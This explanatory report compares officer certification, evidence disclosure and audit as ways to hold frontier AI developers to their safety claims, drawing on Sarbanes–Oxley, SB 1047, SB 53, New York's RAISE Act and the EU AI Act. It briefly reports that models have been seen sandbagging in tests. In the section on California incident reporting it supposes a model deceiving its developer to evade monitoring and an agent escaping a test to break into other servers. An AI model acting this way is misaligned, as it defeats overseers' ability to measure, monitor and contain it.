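# Signed attestation versus full disclosure as accountability tools for frontier AI developers

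## What a signature promises and what evidence shows

Attestation and disclosure are two ways for a law to hold a company to what it says about its products. An attestation, or certification, is a signed statement by a named person that something is true or that the company has met a duty. Disclosure means submitting the evidence itself, such as test records, data and analyses. Both are old tools. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives of listed US companies must certify their financial reports, and drug makers must submit their trial results to regulators.

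Legislators now face the same choice for the companies that build the most capable AI models. These companies test a new model before release, largely by their own methods, and then tell the public that it is safe enough. That statement is a misrepresentation if it is false or if its omissions make it misleading. In September 2026 six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Someone must still decide what the auditors may see and who signs the result.

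### What developers say about their models

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. US statutes usually identify these developers by the computing power they use in training. California's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the frontier by ability, as the models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests.

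Most of these companies have published a safety framework, meaning their own rules for assessing and responding to severe risks. Under a typical rule, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company adds certain protections or holds the model back. At least 12 companies had such frameworks by late 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

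To apply the rules, a developer needs evaluation results, which are measurements from tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks it completes. These results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability with tools, careful prompting or further training. A model that fails a task when simply asked to do it may succeed with a search engine and twenty attempts.

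Evaluation results reach the public mostly through a system card, a document describing a new model's properties and risks that the developer usually releases with the model. A safety case goes further, giving a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the three claims that such arguments usually make: the model lacks the dangerous ability, protections would prevent harm even if the model had that ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. An evaluation result can support any of these claims, but someone still has to argue from "the model failed this test" to "the model is safe to release".

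### Why the finished model cannot settle the matter

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's claims by testing the released model. If a researcher gets the model to produce working instructions for an attack, any claim that it is incapable of doing so is wrong. But failing to get those instructions doesn't prove that the model can't produce them, and most developers' claims are about what their models can't do.

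One obstacle is that the public version of a model has guardrails. The developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters screen its inputs and outputs. A tester who gets a refusal learns little about whether the model could have answered. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that these guardrails can hide the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that query caps may keep outsiders from collecting enough answers for a statistically meaningful result. Developers can avoid the refusals by testing an internal version that has no refusal training, but outsiders can use that version only if the developer lets them.

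Even with unlimited queries, two careful testers may get different numbers, because no one can try every possible prompt and the result depends on which techniques the tester uses. Measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, according to *Safety Under Scaffolding (2026)*. An outsider whose figure is ten points worse than the one in the system card has therefore not shown that anyone lied. Results can also be affected by sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it does elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research, notes that experimenters have observed it.

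The last obstacle is that many of the claims that matter are about the company and its past, which even perfect testing of the finished model could not verify. Examples include how many times the company ran a test, what earlier versions of the model did, and whether a member of the safety team objected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers also have internal systems more capable than those they sell. Outsiders cannot test those systems at all.

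### How much a signature can promise

An attestation can mean a great deal or almost nothing. Suppose someone signs one after a developer tests a new model on 200 questions about dangerous viruses, gets a score below the limit in its framework, and releases the model.

It matters who signs an attestation. The engineer who ran the test knows the records first-hand but probably had no say over the release. The chief executive could have delayed the release but knows about the test only from others' reports. A company can also attest as an organisation, without making any individual personally answerable. OpenAI did roughly this for METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Charnock and colleagues record that OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was useful to METR, which could not see those results, but it left METR relying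 on OpenAI's word.

What the signer claims matters just as much. In the example, the signer could make a factual claim, such as that the model answered 62 of the 200 questions correctly, which can be checked against the records. The signer could also claim that the company followed its framework, but how meaningful that claim is depends on the framework. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, so an officer could swear to having complied with such a rule and hardly ever be wrong.

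The signer could also be claiming to believe that the model is safe enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Test records alone can't settle that question, and two honest officers with the same file could judge it differently. A signer who doesn't believe the statement is lying, and one who has no good grounds for it is careless, but it is much harder to show that the statement itself is false.

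Whether a false signature is punishable also depends on the state of mind the law requires. Suppose the officer signed a statement that every run stayed under the limit, but one run went over and nobody mentioned it. Under strict liability, the officer is liable simply because the statement was false. Under a negligence standard, the officer is liable if a careful person in that job would have asked for the full list of runs. Recklessness requires more, such as signing without looking into a worrying run the officer had heard about. If the law requires knowledge, the officer is liable only if they knew the statement was false, so an officer who never asks is fairly safe.

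California forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Because both conditions must hold, a false statement made sincerely but carelessly is still a violation, which is close to a negligence standard. However, the prohibition applies to the developer, and the law does not require any named officer to sign.

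### How much evidence counts as disclosure

"Full disclosure" is just as broad a term, since the evidence can go to the public, to a regulator or to an auditor. People often use "transparency" loosely for all three, though Brundage and colleagues keep the word for publication. California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers can more easily share more evidence with a smaller audience. Full transcripts of a biological weapons test, for example, could help a regulator but, if published, could also help someone who wants the weapon.

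How raw the material is may matter more than who gets it. Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of detail at which a developer can share its internal evaluations. At the minimal level, the developer only makes assertions about its test runs, for example by answering yes or no to set questions. At the substantial level, it describes its methods and gives the number of test items and the margin of error. At the comprehensive level, it hands over complete internal reports, including transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave and the results of tests on its safeguards. The minimal level, which Charnock and colleagues illustrate with OpenAI's assurance to METR, is an attestation, though perhaps an unsigned one, and hardly counts as disclosure. A summary in a system card gives readers more information, but the company still chooses what to include.

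Finally, a law can require developers to file evidence routinely or only when someone asks. Routine filing provides evidence before anyone suspects a problem, but someone has to review all of it. Disclosure on request is less work for everyone, but a regulator has to know what to ask for, and the records must still exist by then. California law partly addresses the need to preserve records. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the original for five years and, as far as secrecy permits, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

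### Four ways a safety claim can fail

Whether either tool helps depends on what has gone wrong. The simplest failure is an outright false claim, such as a system card that gives a score of 31% when the records show 52%. In this case, a signature gives a particular person a reason not to lie, and anyone who compares the records with the card can discover the lie.

Selective reporting is subtler, because every published sentence may be true. The developer may have run the virus test ten times with different tools and published only the mildest result, or tested the model only with its safeguards on and let readers assume that the underlying model was harmless. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. Submitting evidence doesn't solve this problem if the company chooses what to submit, and even an auditor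 with generous access has to establish that no relevant test run or system has been left out. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and regard it as the central difficulty of the most demanding audits.

A developer can also skip testing, which leaves it with no bad results to conceal and no records to submit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, quotes a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Some of the other four may have tested without reporting it, which would be selective reporting, but outsiders can't distinguish that from not testing. Neither a signature nor a disclosure rule does much about missing tests unless the law, or the framework that the officer signs for, specifies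 which tests the company must run.

The remaining failure is honest error, in which the developer ran the test, reported it fairly and believed the result, but the model had the dangerous ability anyway. Weak elicitation or haste can cause this. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside teams had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Threatening the signer does little here beyond encouraging more care, since the signer already believes the statement. A second team with access to the methods might find the mistake. That access also helps to distinguish honest error from the other failures, because weak elicitation may result from haste or from a preference not to know.

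### Three positions

Supporters of personal certification want a named senior officer to sign that the developer's safety statements are true and not misleading, and to be held personally accountable if they are not. Supporters of submission want the developer to give the evidence behind those statements to a regulator or, as far as possible, to the public, so that others can judge the statements for themselves. Supporters of independent audit want an outside body to examine the confidential evidence and publish a signed opinion on it.

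Signed attestation, disclosure and auditing can be combined. Auditors often ask managers for signed statements, and Brundage and colleagues include such "written representations" among the materials that an AI auditor might use. The disagreement is over which of the three to rely on most, and much of it is about what deters people. An officer who faces a personal penalty may insist on better answers from subordinates, or may calculate that nobody will ever prove what the officer knew. A company that must submit its records may stop slanting its claims, but only if it expects someone competent to read the records, and a regulator with a small staff may not get through a large volume of test logs. Reading the records is part of an auditor's job, but in most industries the company being audited pays the auditor.

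The available evidence also limits what an officer can truthfully sign. A finance chief who certifies accounts can check them against long-settled accounting rules. An officer certifying an AI model has much less to check it against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current tests do not reliably identify dangerous abilities before release. An officer could sign today that the company ran certain tests and got certain scores, but it is far less clear that anyone could truthfully sign that a frontier model is safe.

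## The case for making an officer sign

In a large company, many people may each know part of what has gone wrong, and the chief executive can often say truthfully that nobody mentioned it. Supporters of personal certification want a law that rules out this defense. Bernard Ebbers, the former head of the telecoms company WorldCom, tried it at his 2005 fraud trial, testifying that he knew little about finance or accounting. The jury convicted him, but prosecutors relied heavily on his former finance chief's testimony to show what Ebbers had known.

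### The oath of 2002

WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had hidden billions of dollars in costs, about six months after the energy company Enron collapsed in another accounting scandal. On 27 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed US companies, ordered chief executives and finance chiefs to swear to the accuracy of reports their companies had already filed. The order covered 947 companies with annual revenue of at least $1.2 billion, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2002).

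The SEC's *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* let each officer either sign a set form or explain, also under oath, which facts would make the form incorrect. Either way, the officer had to say whether the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts, had reviewed the statement. The SEC estimated that a response would take about 25 hours on average, and it published the responses.

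The SEC's form, *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002), had officers swear to two main points. To the best of their knowledge, after a review of the reports, the reports contained no untrue statement of a material fact and omitted no material fact whose absence would make the rest misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. The oath therefore covered selective reporting as well as false statements.

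In an SEC (2002) announcement, the agency's chairman, Harvey Pitt, said he wanted executives to swear that their numbers were correct and that "they've left nothing important out". A spokesman told the Journal of Accountancy that the oath would help honest executives, who were under suspicion because of other people's frauds, by letting them vouch for their accounts in public. Investors would also learn sooner if some companies were going to correct their figures.

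A week before the August deadline, only 87 of the 704 companies then due had filed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*. An SEC spokeswoman attributed this to ordinary deadline habits. Nearly all the officers eventually signed. At 16 of the 691 companies due by 14 August, officers filed an explanation or some other wording in place of the form (SEC, 2002). They weren't necessarily hiding anything, because the SEC had warned that even an inadvertent mistake in listing the reports could put an officer in this group.

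### What sections 302 and 906 make officers sign

The 2002 order was a one-time requirement. The SEC had already proposed a permanent certification rule on 14 June, according to its *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). Congress then wrote the duty into the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which President Bush signed on 30 July.

Section 302 of the Act requires both a company's chief executive and its finance chief, or whoever does those jobs under another title, to certify every annual and quarterly report. The first three of its six clauses are about the report itself. Each officer must certify that they have reviewed it (clause 1) and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission (clause 2) and its financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results (clause 3). Clause 3 is there partly because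 accounts can follow every rule and still give a false picture.

Clause 4 covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. The signing officers state that they are responsible for these controls and have designed them so that material information from others in the company reaches the officers. They also state that they tested the controls' effectiveness within the 90 days before the report and that the report includes their conclusions.

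Under clause 5, the officers certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any significant deficiencies in the controls and any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls. They must also identify for the auditors any material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a major error could go uncaught. Clause 6 requires them to say whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation. Another provision prevents a company from weakening the certification by moving its legal home abroad.

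The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" appears in clauses 2 and 3 but not in clause 4. Suppose a sales manager invents revenue and the chief executive doesn't know about it. Her certification under clause 2 is still true, because it only concerns what she knows. But if the company has no procedure that could have alerted her to the fake sales, she is wrong to certify under clause 4 that she designed one.

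Section 906 adds criminal penalties, which are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The same two officers must certify in a written statement attached to each periodic report containing financial statements that the report fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies this knowing that the report falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. Carelessness is not a crime under this section. If the officer acts "willfully" as well as knowingly, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. The section doesn't define "willfully", but in criminal law the word usually means that the person acted on purpose and knew the act was unlawful. An officer who knew the report was deficient but thought that signing it was legal might therefore face only the lower maximums.

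### How the signature is supposed to work

Suppose an AI developer tests a model five times for its ability to help with biological weapons, and one run goes over the limit in the company's safety framework. An engineer tells her manager, who averages the five scores and reports that the model stayed under the limit. The manager's boss shortens that to "passed", and the chief executive repeats it in public. Each of them can say they passed on roughly what they had heard.

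Now suppose that the chief executive has to certify that no run went over the limit. She didn't run the tests, so she asks the head of testing for a sub-certification, a signed assurance from a subordinate on which a senior officer relies. The head of testing wants the same from the manager before signing. The manager, who could previously play down the bad run at no risk to himself, must now either report it or sign a false statement. If he reports it, someone with the power to delay the release will learn of it. This can happen even if the chief executive isn't unusually conscientious, as long as she is worried enough about her own signature to ask for the assurance.

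A certification also makes a prosecutor's job simpler. The general securities fraud offence carries up to 25 years in prison, but a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knowingly carried out a scheme to defraud or to obtain money by false pretences. Under section 906, the prosecutor has a signed, dated statement but must still do the harder part, which is to prove that it was false and that the signer knew it. Sub-certifications can help with this too, because they record who told the officer what, and when.

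The last advantage of certification is that the company can keep dangerous test transcripts and valuable training methods secret, and give the government only a page or two to read. A certification can also cover internal facts that tests of the released model cannot reveal. But nobody outside the company sees the evidence unless something later prompts an investigation, so the public relies on the signer's fear of being caught.

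### California's perjury clause

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, brought the idea to AI. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The June 2024 draft (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) required each developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual certification under penalty of perjury that the developer had complied with the bill. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certifications and publish a summary of its findings.

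The signer was vouching that the company protected the model from theft, could shut it down, and followed a written safety protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent unreasonable risk. The draft specified that reasonable assurance meant less than practical certainty. It also required the protocol to be objective and detailed enough that an outsider could readily tell whether the company had followed it. That requirement matters a good deal because an officer risks little by swearing to the vague rules that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks.

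The draft's second certification was odder, because it was a sworn forecast about a model that did not exist yet. Before training a model, a developer could claim an exemption on the ground that the model would not have a hazardous capability, but had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A developer that made the forecast in good faith and got it wrong was protected if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other duties. Later that month, the amendments proposed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analysis removed the exemption.

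Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) records opponents' main objection to the perjury clause, that a developer could go to prison for an honest mistake. Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, promoted the claim that developers could be jailed "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener replied that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury. He was right about the law, because a perjury conviction in California requires that the person willfully stated something as true while knowing it was false.

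Brookings notes a stronger objection from some critics, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause as a weapon against a developer. Even a weak case can take up years of an executive's life and cost a great deal of money, whatever the verdict. But Brookings also points out that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and rarely win, because intent is hard to prove, and that the penalty serves more to impress on people that they must tell the truth. The rarity of convictions makes the clause less frightening to honest engineers, but also to dishonest executives.

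Wiener amended the bill on 15 August 2024. Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced the certifications with "statements of compliance" sent to the attorney general and removed the penalty of perjury, though existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied. Brookings thought the change might not make much difference because perjury convictions are so rare.

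Another amendment on the same list probably mattered more. It limited the bill's civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company that filed a false statement would have had little to fear from the bill itself if neither resulted. In exchange, the amended bill relied more on disclosure and audits. According to Calvin, developers had to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports and show the attorney general the full versions on request, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented something material could face civil penalties.

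The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, does not require an officer to sign. Legislators also cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), a modest sum for a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million. A supporter of certification would say that a chief executive would find it harder to treat the risk of prison as a business expense.

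### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a February 2026 preprint, makes the fullest recent argument for copying the American accounting law. It argues that AI companies report on their own models' abilities and safety with no outside check and no personal liability for misrepresentation, and that similar conditions produced the accounting scandals. It proposes borrowing personal certification, independent audit, an oversight body and internal controls from Sarbanes–Oxley. It would also ban shifting blame to the AI system itself, in case the law ever comes to treat such systems as legal persons. A human signature fits well with that ban because it settles in advance who answers for the claim. But certification is only one part of the proposal, which also requires auditors, so the success of the whole package would not show that the signature worked.

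Legislators and companies have mostly taken up the other parts. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the House bill, would require yearly independent audits and public registration, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists no executive certification among the bill's duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

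An Illinois bill from February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), includes a narrow certification. The bill would shield a developer from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a report on its model. A developer with such a protocol could also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, and would then have to certify to the state attorney general that the agreement met the bill's terms. A false or misleading certification would violate the Act. The company would make this certification without naming an officer, and it would cover only the terms of the agreement, not whether the model is dangerous or what the tests found.

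Other proposals name an officer without making that person swear to anything. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (2025) would require each developer to identify a corporate officer primarily responsible for carrying out its safety framework. The company would publicly certify its compliance, and the law would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. The state could seek civil penalties, but companies would have 30 days to fix a violation. That grace period is sensible for a late filing, but if it also covered false statements, a company could deceive the public and correct itself only if caught. Quartz (2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic was asking for much more, including mandatory independent testing and government power to block a release.

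Similarly, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require each developer to name someone responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework, for the sake of "direct accountability". ARI relies mostly on government examiners, who would test the models and inspect the company's practices. Naming an officer has some value on its own, because after a failure nobody can dispute whose job it was, but it doesn't determine what happens to that officer.

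### Responsibility without a certificate

British banking law goes further in holding named officers responsible. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The result was the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve the manager before the appointment. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but they must show that he or she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament had first meant to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the plan before it took effect.

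An American officer certifies a particular document on a particular date, whereas a British manager is responsible for an area of work for as long as they run it. For AI, this difference would matter most when a developer skips a test, because there would be no false result for anyone to have certified. A regulator with British-style powers could still ask the head of safety testing why the company had not run the test, if a rule required the company to manage the relevant risk. The regulator would also not need to prove what the manager knew.

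The drawback is vagueness. Bank regulators can draw on decades of experience when they decide what a competent manager would have done. There is much less agreement about what a competent head of frontier model testing would do, and two experts might honestly differ over whether a week of testing was reasonable or negligent.

### Who takes the blame

A common objection to certification is that it produces scapegoats. A company could have someone with an impressive title but little power sign, then blame that person when things go wrong. Sub-certifications could make this worse, because a chief executive can claim to have been deceived by the subordinates who signed them.

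Supporters answer that the law can choose the signer. Section 302 requires both the chief executive and the finance chief to sign, so neither can leave it to the other. SB 1047 was weaker because it accepted a signature from the chief technology officer, who in many companies cannot overrule the chief executive on a release date. A law written to address the scapegoating objection would require the signature of whoever makes the final decision to release the model.

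The knowledge requirement also protects an honest signer, at least from conviction, because an officer deceived by subordinates did not know that the statement was false. An officer with doubts needs a way to express them without resigning. The SEC order of 2002 let officers explain under oath why they could not sign the form. An AI law could do the same, for instance by letting an officer certify every test but one and state what was wrong with that one. Clause 4 of section 302 keeps senior officers responsible for the controls however many assurances they collect from subordinates. But it doesn't stop a company from dismissing an engineer to protect an executive. Preventing that requires separate protection for whistleblowers.

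### Officers who would rather not know

The other, more serious objection is that requiring a signature gives an officer a reason to know less if only knowing falsehoods are punishable. A chief executive might hint that she prefers short summaries, or might not ask why a test took three weeks longer than planned. Staff are good at picking up such cues, and bad news would then stop a level or two below her.

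Clause 4 of section 302 is the main reply. An officer who has certified that material information reaches her can't easily claim in her defense that it didn't. Neighboring provisions of the U.S. Code add a penalty that doesn't depend on what she knew. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay bonuses and profits from selling company shares from the 12 months after the faulty report, and the text doesn't say that the misconduct must have been theirs. American courts also treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court said that the person must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An officer who only preferred short summaries probably wouldn't meet that test.

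So for AI the reply depends on whether a developer can have internal controls worth certifying. In accounting, moving money usually leaves an entry that an auditor can compare with the bank's records. A developer could build something similar, with a register that automatically logs every test run on a new model and a rule that any run over the limit goes straight to the officer who signs. The officer could then certify that the register was complete and that she had read the alerts. This would catch the manager who averaged away the bad run. It would be less effective against a team that informally tries the worrying test on an older copy of the model, sees that the official result would probably be bad, and never starts the official run.

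## The case for submitting the evidence

A complete register of test runs would help an officer sign honestly, but it would stay inside the company, and she might be the only senior person who ever read it. Supporters of submission want the developer to send the register and the records behind it to someone outside, usually a regulator. Some would also publish whatever is safe to publish.

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a working group he convened wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and colleagues, explains that companies design their own safety practices under this approach because they have much of the technical knowledge. They disclose the evidence behind those practices, and public bodies check their claims. Singer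 and colleagues also value the evidence for what it teaches legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act now and may be too late if they wait. Legislators therefore need to learn about the risks even if no company is lying, and they would learn very little from a signed certificate.

### What an outside reader can catch

Anyone can spot some contradictions by comparing a developer's rules with its test results. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding.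 Whether or not that is a good answer, outsiders could question the release only because they had both the rule and the score.

Supporters also expect outside readers to catch developers' self-deception, which a signed attestation can't reveal. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first framework, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a system had crossed a danger threshold, Anthropic would have had to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but pressure like this can mislead honest people.

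Suppose 20 specialists judge whether a model's answers would help a novice grow a virus, and the company's limit is half of them saying yes. Eleven say yes. The testers then decide that three of the eleven misunderstood the question and drop them, which leaves eight out of 17, or 47%. Everyone involved may believe the correction is right, and an officer can swear to the 47% in good faith. A reader with all 20 judgements can ask why all three dropped specialists had said yes.

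Others can also reexamine records later, whereas a certificate preserves only what the signer was willing to say at the time. A transcript that looks harmless in March may look different in September, after researchers have learned how models of that type hide their abilities. Reviewers of drug trials have sometimes reached new conclusions from old files.

### Why silence should count as bad news

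If evidence reassures people, companies with good results have a reason to publish them even if no law requires it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that, under certain conditions, companies with bad results would end up publishing too, an effect economists call unraveling.

Suppose three companies have each tested a model, and the models score 90, 60 and 30 on a safety scale of 0 to 100. Customers know the three scores but not which company got which. The companies can keep quiet but can't lie. If all three keep quiet, customers expect the average, 60, from each. The company with 90 therefore gains by publishing. Customers then know that the two quiet companies have 60 and 30, so they expect 45 from each, and the company with 60 gains by publishing too. Everyone can then work out that the last company's score is 30, even if it keeps quiet.

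The same reasoning works for any number of companies. A company that withholds its results but is safer than the average withholding company gains by disclosing them. Each disclosure lowers the average for the rest, until only the worst companies still withhold. Readers should therefore treat a missing result as bad news, because a company with good results would have shared them.

This only works if publishing does a company little harm. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 20 points, perhaps because the report reveals methods to competitors. The company with 90 still publishes, since it ends up with 70 and would otherwise get 60. But the company with 60 would end up with 40 if it published and 45 if it kept quiet, so the unraveling stops there, and the least safe company is also treated as a 45.

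Customers must also know that a silent company ran the test. Otherwise, its silence is weaker evidence of a bad result, and a company that wants to stay quiet has a reason not to test. Readers of the Future of Life Institute's index could not tell whether the four firms that reported no substantive testing for large-scale dangers had skipped the tests or withheld the results.

Finally, readers have to be suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it or stay silent, but could not lie. A second player, the guesser, then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, guessers should assume that a silent sender has a 1. Senders showed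 the high numbers and often withheld the low ones, but many guessers who met silence guessed too high. Senders expected this, so they had good reason to stay silent. Guessers did better when they repeatedly learned the true number afterwards.

People who read about AI models rarely get that kind of feedback, because few frontier models come out each year and the truth about an unreported test may never emerge. Where its conditions fail, a theory that otherwise supports leaving disclosure to the market becomes an argument for requiring it. A law that lists the required records also makes gaps easier to notice, and a regulator can supply the suspicion that readers lack by treating an unreported test as a failed one.

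### Summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten matters, including how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors and protect unreleased models from theft. The law leaves the substance to the company. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer only has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, which are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

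A company can therefore choose how much to promise in the document that binds it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic kept its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment and published a much thinner framework to satisfy SB 53. If Anthropic lied about following the voluntary policy, it might still violate California's ban on misleading statements by frontier developers about how they manage catastrophic risk. But breaking the policy would not in itself breach the duty to follow the framework.

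SB 53 doesn't require developers to include test logs or transcripts in any routine filing. The transparency report that a large developer publishes with each new model must summarize the risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. The developer must also submit confidential summaries on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public and required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says legislators removed both provisions, and added the good-faith exemption to the ban on misleading statements, to meet opponents' concerns.

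The duty to report accidents is also narrow. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not count.

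New York's RAISE Act, amended to bring it close to California's law, will impose nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027. It also requires a "disclosure statement" about the company rather than its test data. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a large developer must list its business names, addresses, certain owners and contacts for officials, and renew the statement every two years. The state can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement or correct false information in it. New York will receive the same kinds of evidence about the models as California: public summaries, and confidential summaries about internal use.

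New York's law differs from California's mainly in who reads developers' summaries. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance, and the department can write rules to implement the Act, a broad power that California's law doesn't give its agency. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines for failing to report or for sending inaccurate information start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. The department could perhaps use its rules to demand more detailed summaries, but a rule requiring full transcripts might go further than the statute allows.

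### Europe's access to raw records

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to full disclosure to a regulator. Since August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents and information it needs to judge a developer's compliance. If the reply is not enough, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code.

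Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Because the penalty covers incomplete replies, a company that is asked for five test results and sends only the four mildest can break the law even if those four are accurate. The Act holds the company responsible and does not require a named officer to swear to the reply.

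Those powers depend on someone making a request, but the Code of Practice requires routine filing. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory sends the AI Office a report on a new model at about the time it puts the model on the European market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe its evaluations, including how the testers drew out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. The public gets at most a summary with sensitive details removed.

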